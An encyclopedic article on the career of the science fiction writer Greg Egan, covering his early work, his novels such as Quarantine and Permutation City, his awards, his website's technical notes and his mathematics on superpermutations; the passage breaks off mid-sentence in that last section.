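# Greg Egan: the career of a science fiction writer

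## From Perth to full-time writing, 1961–1992

Greg Egan (born in Perth, Western Australia, on 20 August 1961) is an Australian science fiction writer. Readers know him mainly for stories about minds that run as software and universes with unfamiliar physics, and for how much real mathematics and science the stories contain. *Permutation City* (1994) and *Diaspora* (1997) are among his best-known novels. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Egan, Greg* puts him beside the American writer Ted Chiang as perhaps the field's "most rigorous and challenging author of speculations". He has made his living from writing since 1992. Before that he took a mathematics degree, made some amateur films, worked as a computer programmer and wrote a lot of fiction that he now considers poor.

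Egan writes hard science fiction, in which the plot depends on science or mathematics that the author has worked out in detail and kept consistent. The science may be invented, but the story must obey it. In Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Karen Burnham* (2021), Burnham, a physicist and engineer who published a book about Egan in 2014, quotes him on how he checks such work. For *Incandescence*, a novel that relies on general relativity, he compared his calculations with textbooks where they covered the case. For everything else, he could usually find at least three ways to reach a result, and he checked whether they agreed. The writer Michael Swanwick told Strange Horizons that hard science fiction was always rare simply because it is difficult to write.

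In the 1980s, new science fiction writers usually started by posting short stories to magazine editors. *Interzone*, a British magazine founded in 1982 and edited by David Pringle, matters most to this part of Egan's career. In its notice to contributors in *No 61* (1992), the magazine gave postal addresses in Leeds and Brighton, refused responsibility for lost manuscripts and warned that writers who enclosed no return postage would get no reply. American magazines such as *Asimov's Science Fiction* had far more readers; in *Piffle interview* (Farr, 1997), Egan estimated hundreds of thousands. Beginners could also try amateur and low-paying magazines, which set what Egan called "slightly lower hurdles".

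Science fiction fandom is the organised community of readers who run conventions and amateur magazines and vote on several awards. Egan described it to Farr as "a great big social club" with science fiction as the pretext. A writer could sell to *Interzone* or *Asimov's* without having anything to do with it.

### Reading, films and programming

Egan's mother was a librarian, and he had an adult library card from a very early age. He told David Conyers in a 2009 interview for the magazine *Albedo One* that he used it to borrow every new science fiction book that reached the shelves, and that he thought he must have read all the major science fiction in print in English in the 1970s. He singled out Philip K. Dick, for metaphysical themes and artificial minds, and Larry Niven, whom he considered the typical hard science fiction writer of that decade.

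Egan wanted to be a writer from about the age of six. By seven or eight, he planned to write books, make films and work as some kind of scientist. He told Conyers that he tried all three but lacked the temperament to persist with filmmaking or science.

Egan told Marisa O'Keeffe in a 1998 interview that he had been programming since 1975, the year he turned fourteen. At around thirteen he wrote a story about virtual reality, which he remembers as "crappy". He had therefore taken up two of the main subjects of his later fiction before he left school. But he told Russell Blackford in the magazine *Aurealis* in 2009 that for many years afterwards he lacked the technical skill, judgement and focus to say anything interesting about them.

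His formal education ended with a Bachelor of Science degree in mathematics, from the University of Western Australia according to the Wikipedia article *Greg Egan*. In 1997 he told Farr that his mathematics and physics had grown very rusty, that he had only recently moved from popular science books to postgraduate textbooks, and that the popular books had sometimes led him astray. He therefore wrote the fiction that made his name while keeping up with science largely as an interested reader. He did most of the study behind the later technical work on his website after he had become a full-time writer.

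Egan has revealed little about his films and names none of them in the interviews on his website. Carlos Pavón, who interviewed him for the Spanish magazine *Gigamesh* in 1998, called film-making Egan's first passion. Egan told Farr that his technical skills never got past an amateur level and that by 1997 they were "both rusty and obsolete". He ruled out returning to film-making because even as a hobby it would take more time and money than he could spare.

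Egan told Farr that he worked as a programmer, "mostly in jobs supporting medical research of one kind or another". He names no employer and gives no starting date in those interviews, and Burnham adds neither detail in her 2021 interview. These day jobs are plausibly connected to the biotechnology and neurology that fill his stories from 1989 onwards, but Egan does not make the connection in those interviews, and Burnham thinks that his curiosity shaped the writing more than either his degree or his programming did.

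### *An Unusual Angle*

Norstrilia Press, a small Melbourne publisher with roots in fandom, brought out Egan's first book, *An Unusual Angle*, in 1983, when he was twenty-one. The press's historian is Bruce Gillespie, whom Egan cited to Farr as an authority on what fandom is for.

The narrator is a boy at an Australian high school who has a camera inside his skull and cannot get the film out. He has few friends, if any, and goes through four years of lessons, rules and assemblies as though he were filming them. In *An Unusual Angle, Greg Egan*, the reviewer Sauve describes assemblies that the boy narrates shot by shot, with fantasies he retracts a few lines later. For most of the book, a reader can take the camera as a literary device, a delusion or a fact, and only the final chapter comes close to settling which it is. Sauve found the boy's contempt for everyone around him wearing and ended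 up disliking him.

Egan wrote the book while he was still at high school. In a 1996 interview in *Issue 18* of the Australian science fiction magazine Ibn Qirtaiba, he said that he had applied "a slight SF/surrealist distortion" to his own situation, and that the narrator's circumstances and attitude were "pretty much my own". He still thought the novel caught a certain way of responding to boredom and petty authority, but he said that a book-length daydream needs either much more structure or much more invention than he had given it. By 2009 he was harsher, and told Conyers that the novel "wasn't very good" and was more or less irrelevant to his development as a writer.

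That last judgement goes a little too far. Sauve points out that the boy explains the camera with the kind of exotic biology found in Egan's later stories, and that he uses scientific concepts whenever he has to explain anything. The *Ibn Qirtaiba* interviewer noticed that a camera implanted in the body reappears in the 1995 novel *Distress*. But Egan is surely right about the book as a step in his career, since it led to no second novel for nine years.

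### Horror

He kept writing through the 1980s without settling on one kind of story. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists "Artifact", published in the Australian anthology *Dreamworks* in 1983, as hard science fiction, and describes some of his other early stories as fantasy. Blackford, who had co-edited a 1985 anthology that included an Egan story, told him in 2009 that the early work had given little hint of his later writing. "Artifact" is a small exception because it is hard science fiction.

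For a few years Egan seemed most likely to become a horror writer. He wrote a vampire novel, *The Effects of Feeding*, which has never appeared in print, and Pringle bought two of his horror stories for *Interzone*. The better known, "Scatter My Ashes", ran in the Spring 1988 issue. Egan told Pavón that it was about an endlessly reincarnated being who lives inside every serial killer and was created by the media's obsession with them. He thought it was his best horror story. AustLit, a database of Australian literature, records a reprint in the second annual volume of *The Year's Best Fantasy and Horror*. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Interzone Readers Poll 1989* lists it among the stories that the magazine's readers voted for, some way behind the winners, David Brin and Eric Brown. According to the Wikipedia article, it was also nominated for the 1989 Ditmar, an award that Australian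 fandom runs at its national convention.

Egan had trouble with horror in novels rather than in short stories. He told Pavón that his early horror stories were built like dreams and made no sense if taken realistically. The imagery could sometimes make this work in a short story, but when he tried the same technique in a novel, he kept wanting to supply a coherent explanation for everything that happened. In his view, horror novels that do that "just end up being bad science fiction".

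Egan still includes "Scatter My Ashes", "Mind Vampires" and "Neighbourhood Watch" in *Works Online*, his list of stories that readers can find online. AustLit classifies all three as horror.

### "The Cutie"

In 1988 Egan decided to try to make a career of writing. He told Pavón that he had expected to need at least fifteen or twenty years before he could live on it.

*Interzone* published "The Cutie" in its May/June 1989 issue. Egan's "Scatter My Ashes" had appeared there earlier, although Wikipedia calls "The Cutie" his first story in the magazine. Frank, the main character, badly wants a baby but can find no woman willing to carry one or donate an egg, so he buys a Cutie kit and carries the result himself. A Cutie is a manufactured creature that looks and behaves like a human infant, and its makers have designed it to die at age four.

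Egan explained where the idea came from in a January 1993 interview with Jeremy G. Byrne and Jonathan Strahan for the Australian magazine *Eidolon*, excerpted in Internet Infidels' *Greg Egan*. He had read that childless adults in the United States were buying themselves Cabbage Patch dolls, a toy craze of the 1980s, and that one couple had had theirs exorcised. He was never sure the part about the exorcism was true.

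Both stories give a public craze a physical form. In "Scatter My Ashes" the appetite for news about murderers produces a supernatural being, and Egan does not explain how it could exist. In "The Cutie" the appetite for dolls produces a consumer product with a method of manufacture and a fixed lifespan, and the plot comes from what those specifications do to a man who has grown attached to the one he bought. Egan has moved from the supernatural to biotechnology, and he now gives the reader a reason for each event. His wish to explain everything, which had got in the way of his horror novel, drives this story.

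The change had a moral side too. In the *Eidolon* interview Egan attacked what he called motherhood statements, sentiments that nobody could object to, and the feel-good stories that "cave in at the end" and confirm whatever the reader already wanted to believe. He admitted to having written some himself and thought such stories should be burned, which gave the interview its title, "Burning the Motherhood Statements". He argued that any lasting ethical position had to start from how brains work and how emotions and decisions come about. "The Cutie" fits these views fairly well, since it offers Frank no way out of the bargain he has made.

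Pringle's response mattered more than the sale. Egan told Blackford that the two horror stories had been "reasonably competent and atmospheric", but that Pringle wrote of this one, "This is good, send me more like this." Egan credits that encouragement with saving him from another ten years of trying to become the next Clive Barker, the British horror writer.

This recollection dates from twenty years later and must make the events neater than they were. Egan had already published a hard science fiction story in 1983, and he has named other influences that pushed him the same way in the 1980s. One was Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, a novel about engineered cells that become intelligent, which revived his interest when he had almost given up on science fiction. Another was irritation with cyberpunk, the decade's fashionable style of story about hackers and computer networks. He thought most of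 its writers wasted the philosophical possibilities of virtual reality and artificial intelligence on thin crime plots. Burnham suspects that many of the early story ideas came from *Mind Children* (1988), a non-fiction book by the roboticist Hans Moravec about the future of robots and human minds. Pringle's note probably did less to give Egan his subject than to show him which of the several things he was doing an editor would pay for.

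Egan's own database provides a firmer record of these years. It lists every story he had published, with the date he first wrote it, where he first submitted it, who rejected it and who finally accepted it. He sent it to Burnham, who used it to build the timeline for her book. In 1996 he told Ibn Qirtaiba that it had taken him twenty years to reach the point where 90 per cent of what he wrote got into print.

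### Leaving the day job

Egan's career advanced quickly after "The Cutie". He had a story in *Asimov's* by January 1990, and around the time of the *Eidolon* interview he was writing seven or eight stories a year. In 1992 the London publisher Legend brought out *Quarantine*, his first novel for a mass market. He began writing full time that same year, four years after his 1988 decision, when he had allowed at least fifteen years.

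The novel probably made it possible for Egan to write full-time. He told Farr in 1997 that he would have to get a day job if he wrote only short stories, because he could not make a living from them. He has not published what he earned in 1992, so this is an inference.

In the *Eidolon* interview of January 1993, Egan said that it was "too early to quit my day job forever". When Farr put this to him four years later, he did not dispute the quotation, but answered that he had supported himself by writing since 1992, the year that AustLit and Burnham also give. The two statements are compatible. The *Eidolon* interview took place some time before it was published, so Egan may have spoken when he had only just stopped work or was about to. The word "forever" also suggests that he was talking about whether the income would last. He had published one novel with a large publisher, and in the same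 interview he said that he was not really qualified to call himself a novelist yet.

In 1997 Egan told Farr that he hoped to keep writing full-time indefinitely, but that there was no guarantee because publishing was sure to go through major upheavals. Going back to programming had also become difficult. He thought his computer skills were not all that dated, but that employers were likely to balk at the long gap, and he reckoned he was by then "very nearly unemployable".

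## The books and awards of the 1990s

Egan gave up his day job the year *Quarantine* came out, so the books that followed had to support him. Between 1992 and 1999 he published five novels with London publishers, and two story collections. In most of these books he takes a doubtful idea from physics or the philosophy of mind, supposes it is true, and works out what would follow.

### *Quarantine*

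One night the stars disappear when a dark sphere encloses the solar system. People call it the Bubble, and nobody knows who built it or why. Thirty-three years later Nick Stavrianos, a former policeman and now a private investigator, takes a job looking for a woman with an intellectual disability who has vanished from a nursing home. He tracks her to New Hong Kong, where an organisation called the Ensemble captures him and alters his brain to make him sincerely loyal to it. The Ensemble makes him bodyguard to a physicist, Po-Kwai, and he learns from her what it is studying.

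The subject is the quantum measurement problem. Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a wave function, which assigns a number called an amplitude to every place the particle might be. Squaring the size of the amplitude gives the probability of finding the particle there. *Quantum Mechanics and Quarantine*, an essay Egan put on his website in 2008, gives the example of an electron with amplitudes of 0.6 and –0.8 in two places, which makes the probabilities 0.36 and 0.64.

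Because amplitudes can be negative, they can cancel. Suppose a photon can reach a point on a screen through either of two slits, with an amplitude of 0.1 by one route and –0.1 by the other. The total is zero, so the photon never lands there, although adding the two probabilities would give 0.02. Experiments show this cancelling, so both routes must somehow have been open at once. Yet a measurement always finds the particle in one place, and a second measurement straight afterwards finds it in the same place. Physicists call the disappearance of the other possibilities the collapse of the wave function, and they disagree about when, or whether, it happens.

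Egan's essay lists six positions on this. For *Quarantine* he adapted the one in which an observer causes the collapse, though he doubts any physicist has held it very seriously. In the novel, only human beings can cause the collapse, because of a special structure in their brains, and every possibility survives until a human looks. He told Conyers that he thought it might be fun if other conscious beings objected to humans "running around annihilating alternatives", and that objection is the motive for the Bubble.

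The plot depends on a way of switching the ability off. When Nick stops collapsing himself and nobody else observes him, he exists as a mixture of versions, each doing something different. Egan calls this being smeared. Nick can then choose which version becomes the real one. An online discussion between Egan and Sullivan (2008) gives the example of throwing a pair of dice and guaranteeing two sixes. Nick uses the same method to get past locks and guards.

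Egan wrote of the premise in the essay, "I don't actually believe it for a moment", and added that he had said as much in interviews when the book came out. His reason is that perception and memory are physical processes like any others. An electron that leaves a trail of droplets in a cloud chamber has already affected a large object, and a person who later notices the trail adds nothing.

Egan thought a science fiction novel was entitled to one outrageous hypothesis, but he winced at the feats that would still be impossible if the reader granted it. Every molecule of air that Nick disturbs while smeared will move differently depending on what he did, so the surroundings retain a trace of each version. The versions then stop interfering with one another, which physicists call decoherence, and Nick can no longer favour the outcome he wants.

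The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson alerted Egan to another difficulty, which comes from a 1997 paper by Charles Bennett and three colleagues. Sixteen quantum bits can represent all 65,536 sixteen-digit binary numbers at once, and a quantum computer could test every one of them in a single run. But a measurement at the end yields only one result, which is very unlikely to be the useful one. Bennett and his colleagues proved that no general method makes such a machine as fast as 65,536 ordinary computers working in parallel. Most of Nick's exploits amount to this kind of search. Egan's one possible excuse was that a brain that really collapsed wave functions would imply new physics, in which the proof might not hold.

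Colin Harvey, looking back at *Quarantine* for Strange Horizons, thought it perhaps the most notable first science fiction novel of 1992. He knew about *An Unusual Angle* but called it almost mainstream. He found the ending stunning and the control astonishing for such an early book, though he complained that the Ensemble sub-plot fades in and out for long stretches. The novel won the 1993 Ditmar for long fiction.

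### *Permutation City*

Egan developed his next novel, *Permutation City* (1994), from "Dust", a story that *Asimov's* published in 1992. He told Blackford that he had wanted to take as seriously as possible what it would mean to be software. Ross Farnell (2000), in *Attempting Immortality*, describes how Egan cut the story up and scattered the pieces through the novel. The chapter headings and every line of a twenty-line poem at the front are anagrams of the title. The anagrams reflect the novel's subject, which is what happens to a mind when somebody rearranges its parts.

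A Copy is a person recreated as software from a scan of the brain and body. Its simulated body is a patchwork that gives the mind roughly the sensations it expects, without any real chemistry underneath. Computing time is expensive. Even the richest Copies live seventeen times more slowly than people outside, and poorer ones are slower still. Egan admitted to O'Keeffe that he had glossed over the difficulty of scanning. A scan would have to identify trillions of connections between billions of neurons, measure the strength of each, and perhaps also find which genes were active in every cell. He thought this might take another fifty years after computers became powerful enough to run a Copy.

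Paul Durham makes a Copy of himself, removes its ability to shut itself down and experiments on it. The Copy counts aloud while a computer calculates the successive moments of its experience in the usual order, then in reverse, then in pieces scattered over time and around the world. Each time, the Copy feels itself counting normally. Egan explains in *The Dust Theory* that this seemed the simplest way to dramatise the idea that how a Copy's states are arranged in time or space should make no difference to what it experiences.

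Durham reasons that if order and place do not matter, the moments of a mind must be connected by their content, since each contains memories that fit the one before. The computer merely brings those moments into existence. Durham concludes that any events forming the same pattern would serve equally well, however widely they were scattered. He pictures the universe as a cloud of such events, the dust, with no built-in space or time, and thinks it contains every possible pattern. A Copy would therefore carry on after someone stopped its program, because its next moment would exist in the dust anyway.

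The step from computing a mind out of order to not computing it at all is surely the hardest to accept. One objection is that a series of states cannot be conscious unless each state causes the next. Egan replies that, according to the dust theory, causality is nothing more than correlations between states, so anyone who raises the objection has already assumed the theory is false. He does not take the theory very seriously, and he later published an argument against it on his website.

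Durham sells wealthy Copies places in a new universe that will need no hardware once he has started it. He also hires Maria Deluca, a programmer skilled with the Autoverse, a simulated world with simple but strict physical laws, to design a planet on which life could evolve. He believes in his idea enough to kill himself after starting the new universe. The Copies wake in a city where nobody ever has to die. Ages later, intelligent insect-like creatures have evolved on Maria's planet, and they find an explanation of their world that requires no creator. Durham had relied on the idea that observers hold a universe together by making sense of it, and the creatures do this better than the Copies. Their physics starts to override the physics of the city, which falls apart.

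Farnell admires the book but doubts that a Copy could be a person. He argues that simulating a body is not the same as having one, and cites the physicist Roger Penrose, who believes that consciousness needs something no computer program can provide. When Pavón raised such doubts in 1998, Egan said that Penrose's intuition had misled him into comparing the most primitive computers with the most sophisticated brains. Egan assumes in the novel that computation can reproduce everything that matters in a brain, so a reader who agrees with Penrose will reject the novel's argument before it reaches the dust theory.

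*Permutation City* won the 1995 John W. Campbell Memorial Award for the best science fiction novel of the year, which is separate from the former Campbell award for new writers. The Center for the Study of Science Fiction's *The John W. Campbell Memorial Award* lists Michael Bishop's *Brittle Innings* in second place, with no third place. A small jury debates the nominated novels and then votes. It gave no first prize in 1994. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *John W Campbell Memorial Award*, the jurors are academic critics and science fiction writers, and people have occasionally called their choices overintellectual. Their taste probably helped *Permutation City*.

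In *Distress* (1995), a journalist covers a physics conference on an artificial island and meets people who believe the universe exists only because someone will explain it. *Diaspora* (1997) begins about a thousand years from now, when most people are software. It follows the survivors of an astrophysical disaster that devastates those who still have bodies.

### *Axiomatic* and "Learning to Be Me"

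The best-known story in *Axiomatic* (1995), *Learning to Be Me*, first appeared in *Interzone* in July 1990, where it took up seven pages, according to AustLit's *Learning to Be Me*. The narrator is six when his parents tell him he has a small dark jewel inside his skull. The opening of Egan's *Learning to Be Me* (1995) explains that the jewel receives everything his senses receive. A device called the teacher compares the jewel's thoughts with those of his brain, and whenever they differ, it slightly rebuilds the jewel until they match. After years of this, the jewel thinks whatever the brain thinks.

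Everyone has a jewel because, unlike the brain, it does not decay. At some point in adult life, a surgeon removes the brain and gives the jewel control of the body, which people call switching. Those who have switched say they feel the same as ever. The narrator sees that this proves nothing, since a perfect imitation would say so too. He worries about it through an affair at sixteen and, later, a marriage. He finds no help in the work of philosophers, and eventually he books the operation.

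One day his body stops obeying him. It walks and talks as though nothing were wrong, while he watches helplessly. The teacher has broken down, so his thoughts and the brain's have begun to diverge. No surgeon has switched him yet, so the brain must still control the body. Since he doesn't control it, he must be the jewel, though he has spent his life believing he was the man. The operation goes ahead, the surgeon destroys the brain, and the jewel takes over the body and the marriage without anyone noticing.

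Personal Anthology's *‘Learning to Be Me’ by Greg Egan* (2025) singles out the question of how anyone could tell whether he was the backup. The narrator cannot tell until the teacher fails. The brain and the jewel have the same memories and think the same sentences, including "I am the brain", so the story's "I" fits either of them. Neither looking inward nor asking friends can settle which one he is. Egan needed the breakdown to make the narrator one or the other.

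By the end of the breakdown there were two minds with different thoughts, and one of them died. This does not show whether switching kills people when the teacher works properly. Someone who thinks a person is a pattern of thought can still say an ordinary switch loses nothing, while someone who thinks a person is a particular brain will say it is always fatal. There is also something unpleasant about the years before the fault, when the teacher erased any thought the jewel might have had for itself.

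Egan came closest to giving his own view when he told Blackford about a documentary on a man who had lost his memory at thirty-seven. A philosopher in the film said there was no right answer to whether the man was still the same person, and Egan agreed. But he disliked slogans about the self being an illusion, because being wrong about what something is like does not make it unreal. He used the jewel again in "Closer" (1992). When Pavón asked whether he might write a whole novel about it, he said he might one day include jewels in a novel as incidental technology. He thought this could be tricky, since he did not want to repeat "Learning to Be Me" or turn the jewel into a gimmick that characters accept without question.

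It is tempting to call *Axiomatic* Egan's breakthrough collection, but the dates are against it. Fifteen of its eighteen stories had appeared in magazines between 1990 and 1992. "The Cutie" was older still, and only "Seeing" and "A Kidnapping" were from 1995. Readers of the two main magazines had already voted for many of them:

| Story | Readers' poll | Place |
|---|---|---|
| "The Cutie" | *Interzone*, 1990 | 5th |
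| "Learning to Be Me" | *Interzone*, 1991 | 1st |
| "Axiomatic" | *Interzone*, 1991 | 2nd |
| "Eugene" | *Interzone*, 1991 | 7th |
| "The Safe-Deposit Box" | *Asimov's*, 1991 (novelette) | 4th |
| "The Caress" | *Asimov's*, 1991 (novelette) | 7th |
| "The Infinite Assassin" | *Interzone*, 1992 | 1st |
| "Into Darkness" | *Asimov's*, 1993 (novelette) | 2nd |
| "Unstable Orbits in the Space of Lies" | *Interzone*, 1993 | 4th |

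Gardner Dozois, who edited *Asimov's* and an annual anthology of the year's best science fiction, put both "Learning to Be Me" and "The Caress" in the anthology's eighth volume. Farr quotes him calling Egan "perhaps the hottest and fastest-rising new writer" to appear in the field in the nineties. Egan had been publishing since 1983, but hardly anyone had noticed. In a note accompanying Egan's *Zeitgeber*, the publisher also credits his short fiction of the early 1990s with establishing him.

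By the time *Axiomatic* came out, Egan had published two novels with London houses. The collection made the stories available to people who had never bought *Interzone*, and Egan told Conyers that it had sold pretty well, although his novels generally sell better. A second collection, *Luminous* (1998), gathered ten stories from the years that followed, including one about two researchers who find a contradiction in arithmetic.

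### "Oceanic"

Egan told Farr in 1997 that he had a 20,000-word novella on the way that was too complicated to summarise briefly. *Asimov's* published "Oceanic" in August 1998. Martin, the narrator, grows up on a distant planet among people who worship Beatrice, the daughter of God. When he is a boy, his older brother persuades him to undergo a ritual in which he sinks into the ocean attached to a weight. As he runs out of air, he feels Beatrice's love fill him, and he builds his life on the certainty of that love. Later, as a scientist, he learns from research on the ocean's microbes that they release a chemical that produces the same feeling.

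The idea behind "Oceanic" is simple by Egan's standards. A religious experience may be completely sincere and still have a cause that has nothing to do with God. Most of the novella is about how this affects Martin, who has loved his faith and does not want to lose it. The novella is much gentler than Egan's remark in a 1993 *Eidolon* interview, excerpted by Internet Infidels, that the premises of most religions were "pure wishful thinking". In the same interview, he said that he had been brought up as a Christian and kept many of the values.

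The novella "Oceanic" won three awards in 1999, all by popular vote. The readers of *Asimov's* chose it as the best novella the magazine had printed in 1998, and the magazine's publisher announced the result in Pittsburgh on 1 May (Locus Online, 1999). Ian R. MacLeod's "The Summer Isles" came second (Science Fiction Awards Database, *Asimov's Reader Poll 1999*). On 3 July, "Oceanic" won the Locus Award for best novella, which is decided by an annual poll run by *Locus*, the field's trade magazine. Locus Online's *Locus Awards Winners* (1999) also lists Egan's "The Planck Dive", about a voyage into a black hole, as joint winner for best novelette with Bruce Sterling's "Taklamakan".

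"Oceanic" then won the Hugo Award for Best Novella on 4 September, at the World Science Fiction Convention in Melbourne. *1999 Hugo Awards* records 438 valid final ballots from convention members. "Oceanic" beat finalists including Ted Chiang's "Story of Your Life", later the basis of the film *Arrival*. "The Planck Dive" was a finalist for Best Novelette but lost to "Taklamakan". Egan had been a Hugo finalist three times before, with "Cocoon" in 1995 and with "Luminous" and "TAP" in 1996.

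### Ideas and characters

The most common complaint about these books is that they neglect the characters in favour of the ideas. According to *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, Egan's earlier work tended to explain concepts at the expense of characterisation, while "Oceanic" is a later story that develops both. Harvey mentions the charge that Egan's characters are "cold, even mechanical" and thinks it is partly justified. He adds that Nick in *Quarantine* is cold because he has suppressed his grief for his murdered wife.

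When Conyers put the complaint to him in 2009, Egan replied that some readers expect every character to have a quota of relationship and family problems. He said these readers cannot believe that a real person might care most about scientific ideas, although the history of science is full of such people. He saw little point in writing about science "through the eyes of someone who'd rather be down the pub".

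That is a good defence of choosing obsessive characters, but it does not quite answer the objection, because an obsessive can still be vivid or flat. Egan had conceded more in 1998, when he told O'Keeffe that he hoped he was getting better at characterisation, and that *Distress* was an improvement on the earlier novels. He also said that he had to write *Permutation City* and *Diaspora* as plainly as possible because their technical material was difficult, and subtler prose would have made them incomprehensible. He had a further excuse in *Diaspora*, because people who have been software for centuries ought not to resemble us much. He thought the worst mistake would have been to make them too familiar.

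Egan told Conyers that he usually starts with an idea and then looks for the character and setting in which it will have the most impact. When this works, the character and the idea are hard to separate. For "Reasons to Be Cheerful" (1997), his favourite of his own short stories, he spent a few years wondering how to write about someone who could choose exactly what made him happy. Then he realised that the story would be far more poignant if that person had first lost the ability to be happy at all. He made the character a boy who has had surgery for a brain tumour.

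In *Teranesia* (1999), a man follows his sister back to the Indonesian island where they lived as children and where animals are now evolving in strange ways. Harvey thought it much better than *Quarantine*, largely because its characters are both warm and flawed, and considered one of them Egan's most rounded.

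## The website: notes on the books, essays and mathematics

Egan created his home page on 25 October 1997, the year *Diaspora* came out, and still maintains it. In April 2026 the front page listed his latest books and magazine stories, with links to shops that sell them. The rest of the site is more unusual, with free stories, interviews, essays, an index to *Interzone*, interactive programs and long technical notes on the novels. He has often added material well after the book it concerns. He added the essay on *Quarantine* sixteen years after the novel, and his answers to readers of *Permutation City* thirteen years after that book.

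The technical notes contain calculations that would have interrupted the stories. Those for *Orthogonal*, a trilogy of novels from 2011 to 2013, show how much physics follows from one changed sign. Suppose a ship in our universe flies to a star three light years away and takes five years by the clocks at home. In relativity, the time on board is found by subtraction, 5² − 3² = 4², so the crew ages four years. Egan changes the minus to a plus. In the universe of *Orthogonal*, a trip that covers the same distance in four years of home time lasts five years for the crew, because 4² + 3² = 5². The plot depends on this change, as a planet in danger sends out a ship so fast that generations of scientists can live and work aboard while only a few years pass at home.

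Egan also gives that universe plants that feed themselves by shining at night, and on the website he derives the physics behind them. The same plus sign applies to energy and momentum, so the square of an object's energy and the square of its momentum add up to a fixed total. An object therefore has the most energy when it is at rest and loses some as it speeds up. Matter that gives off energy as light must speed up, and the plants live on that motion. Applied to waves, the same sum means that light has no single speed and that violet light travels faster than red. The characters discover much of this in the novels, but Egan's notes set out the equations and extend them to electromagnetism, thermodynamics and quantum mechanics.

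### The Dust Theory FAQ

By March 2007, readers had been sending Egan the same questions about *Permutation City* for almost thirteen years. He collected six of them on one page, with his answers. Most are about Durham's dust theory.

Some readers objected that Durham could not run his Copy backwards, because the computer would have to start with the state of the simulated brain and body ten seconds ahead, and nobody could work that out without first calculating thousands of states in between. Egan agrees that this is almost certainly true. He suggests a version that would work, in which the computer calculates the states in between, but in a code so obscure that only the final state appears in the ordinary form. He left this out of the novel because he thought the basic concept was complicated enough already and that the addition would make too many readers give up.

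After he posted the page, a reader named Jack Boyce told him about Hashlife, an algorithm that can sometimes skip huge numbers of steps in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Egan found it very interesting but doubted it would help with a human body. Hashlife speeds up some patterns more than others, and those that carry out complex computations are unlikely to gain much.

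Other readers pointed out that the experiments would prove nothing even if Durham could do them. The Copy's starting state determines what it will remember and say at the end, whatever order the computer works in, so its report that everything felt normal is no evidence. Egan accepts this too, and notes that the Copy realises it in the book. He argues that a man obsessed with these ideas might well try the experiment anyway, in case something surprised him. That seems fair as a point about character, but it leaves the theory with no experimental support, even inside the novel.

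Some readers asked why anyone in the story would bother to do anything if the dust contains every possible life, since versions of them will succeed and fail whatever they do. Egan replies that some people would become passive and others would not, and that he "chose the more interesting story". He doesn't try to show that carrying on would be rational.

A deeper objection to the ending is that if every pattern containing observers persists, the creatures on Maria's planet should have no power to break up the city of the Copies, which ought to continue in the dust like everything else. Egan concedes that the ending goes against what he calls the "pure" dust theory. He wrote it to dramatise a dissatisfaction with the theory that he had never managed to make precise, and the FAQ contains his best attempt. Our universe obeys simple laws that hold everywhere, but observers could keep existing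 with far less order. If the dust held every pattern with observers in it, observers living among chaotic events would outnumber those living under uniform laws by billions to one, and we should expect to be in the majority. Since we are not, Egan takes the order around us as strong evidence that the pure theory is false.

Physicists use similar reasoning against theories in which most observers would be brief accidents. The argument is probably the best available objection to the dust theory, but it needs a way of counting patterns, and Egan does not give one. If there are infinitely many patterns of both kinds, "billions to one" has no obvious meaning without a way to compare them.

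In December 2009 Egan added a note about a mistake in *Permutation City* that the mathematician Yair Glasner had found. In the novel, Durham starts his new universe in a state that no earlier state could have produced, which mathematicians call a Garden-of-Eden configuration. He reasons that if he can later trace his history back to such a state, it must be his true history, and he will know that he is sane. But Edward Moore and John Myhill had proved that a system of this kind has Garden-of-Eden configurations only if some of its states have more than one possible past. Anyone tracing the history backwards might reach one of those states and be unable to tell which past was the real one.

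The last question is what Egan most regrets about the book. He answers that it is his "uncritical" treatment of the planet where intelligent life evolves inside the Autoverse. Some years after publication, he realised that evolving intelligence from micro-organisms in this way would mean letting billions of creatures that can feel live, struggle and die. Anyone who did so would, he writes, "have to be utterly morally bankrupt". Our own ancestors went through the same thing, but he does not think this gives us the right to inflict it on others.

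He also thought the question might soon become practical. Programmers already used genetic algorithms, which copy programs with small changes and keep the ones that do best. Egan did not object to this for simple tasks, but he thought it would be "an abomination" to breed, test and kill millions of sentient programs, and that the first artificial intelligence made that way would have every right to despise its makers. His argument depends on the creatures being able to suffer, but *Permutation City* had already assumed that software can have experiences, so he could hardly make an exception for the insects. The regret is also awkward for the novel, because the ending needs those creatures.

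### Superpermutations

On 26 September 2018, John Baez, a mathematician at the University of California, Riverside, posted on Twitter about a mathematical pattern that holds for a while and then fails. Quanta Magazine's *Mystery Math Whiz and Novelist Advance Permutation Problem* (2018) reports that the post interested Egan, who had a new result within a few weeks.

The pattern concerns superpermutations, which are strings that contain every ordering of a set of symbols as an unbroken run. Three symbols have six orderings, and the nine-symbol string 123121321 contains them all. Its three-symbol runs, from left to right, are 123, 231, 312, 121, 213, 132 and 321. All of these are orderings except 121, which repeats a symbol. Writing the six orderings one after another would take eighteen symbols, so the overlaps halve the length. The question is how short such a string can be.

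Egan explains the older method on his website. The string for two symbols, 121, contains the orderings 12 and 21. Writing each ordering twice with a 3 in between gives 12312 and 21321, and overlapping these at the shared 2 gives 123121321, the string for three symbols. The same method turns a string for three symbols into one for four, and so on. Each step adds n! to the length, where n is the new number of symbols and n! means 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to n. The total length is therefore 1! + 2! + ... + n!, or 1, 3, 9, 33 and 153 for the first five cases.

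For about twenty years, mathematicians thought this was probably the shortest possible length for any number of symbols, and it is for up to five. In 2014 Robin Houston, a mathematician who works in data visualisation, found a string for six symbols with 872 characters, one fewer than the formula gives. This disproved the conjecture, as Weisstein notes in *Superpermutation*.

Houston had treated the task as a version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Each ordering is a city, and the distance from one to another is the number of symbols that must be added to the string to get there. Adding a 1 to 1234 makes 12341, which ends in the new ordering 2341, so the distance is one. Adding 2 and then 1 makes 123421, which ends in 3421 but also contains the block 2342, which is not an ordering, so the distance is two. The shortest route that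 visits every ordering gives the shortest superpermutation.

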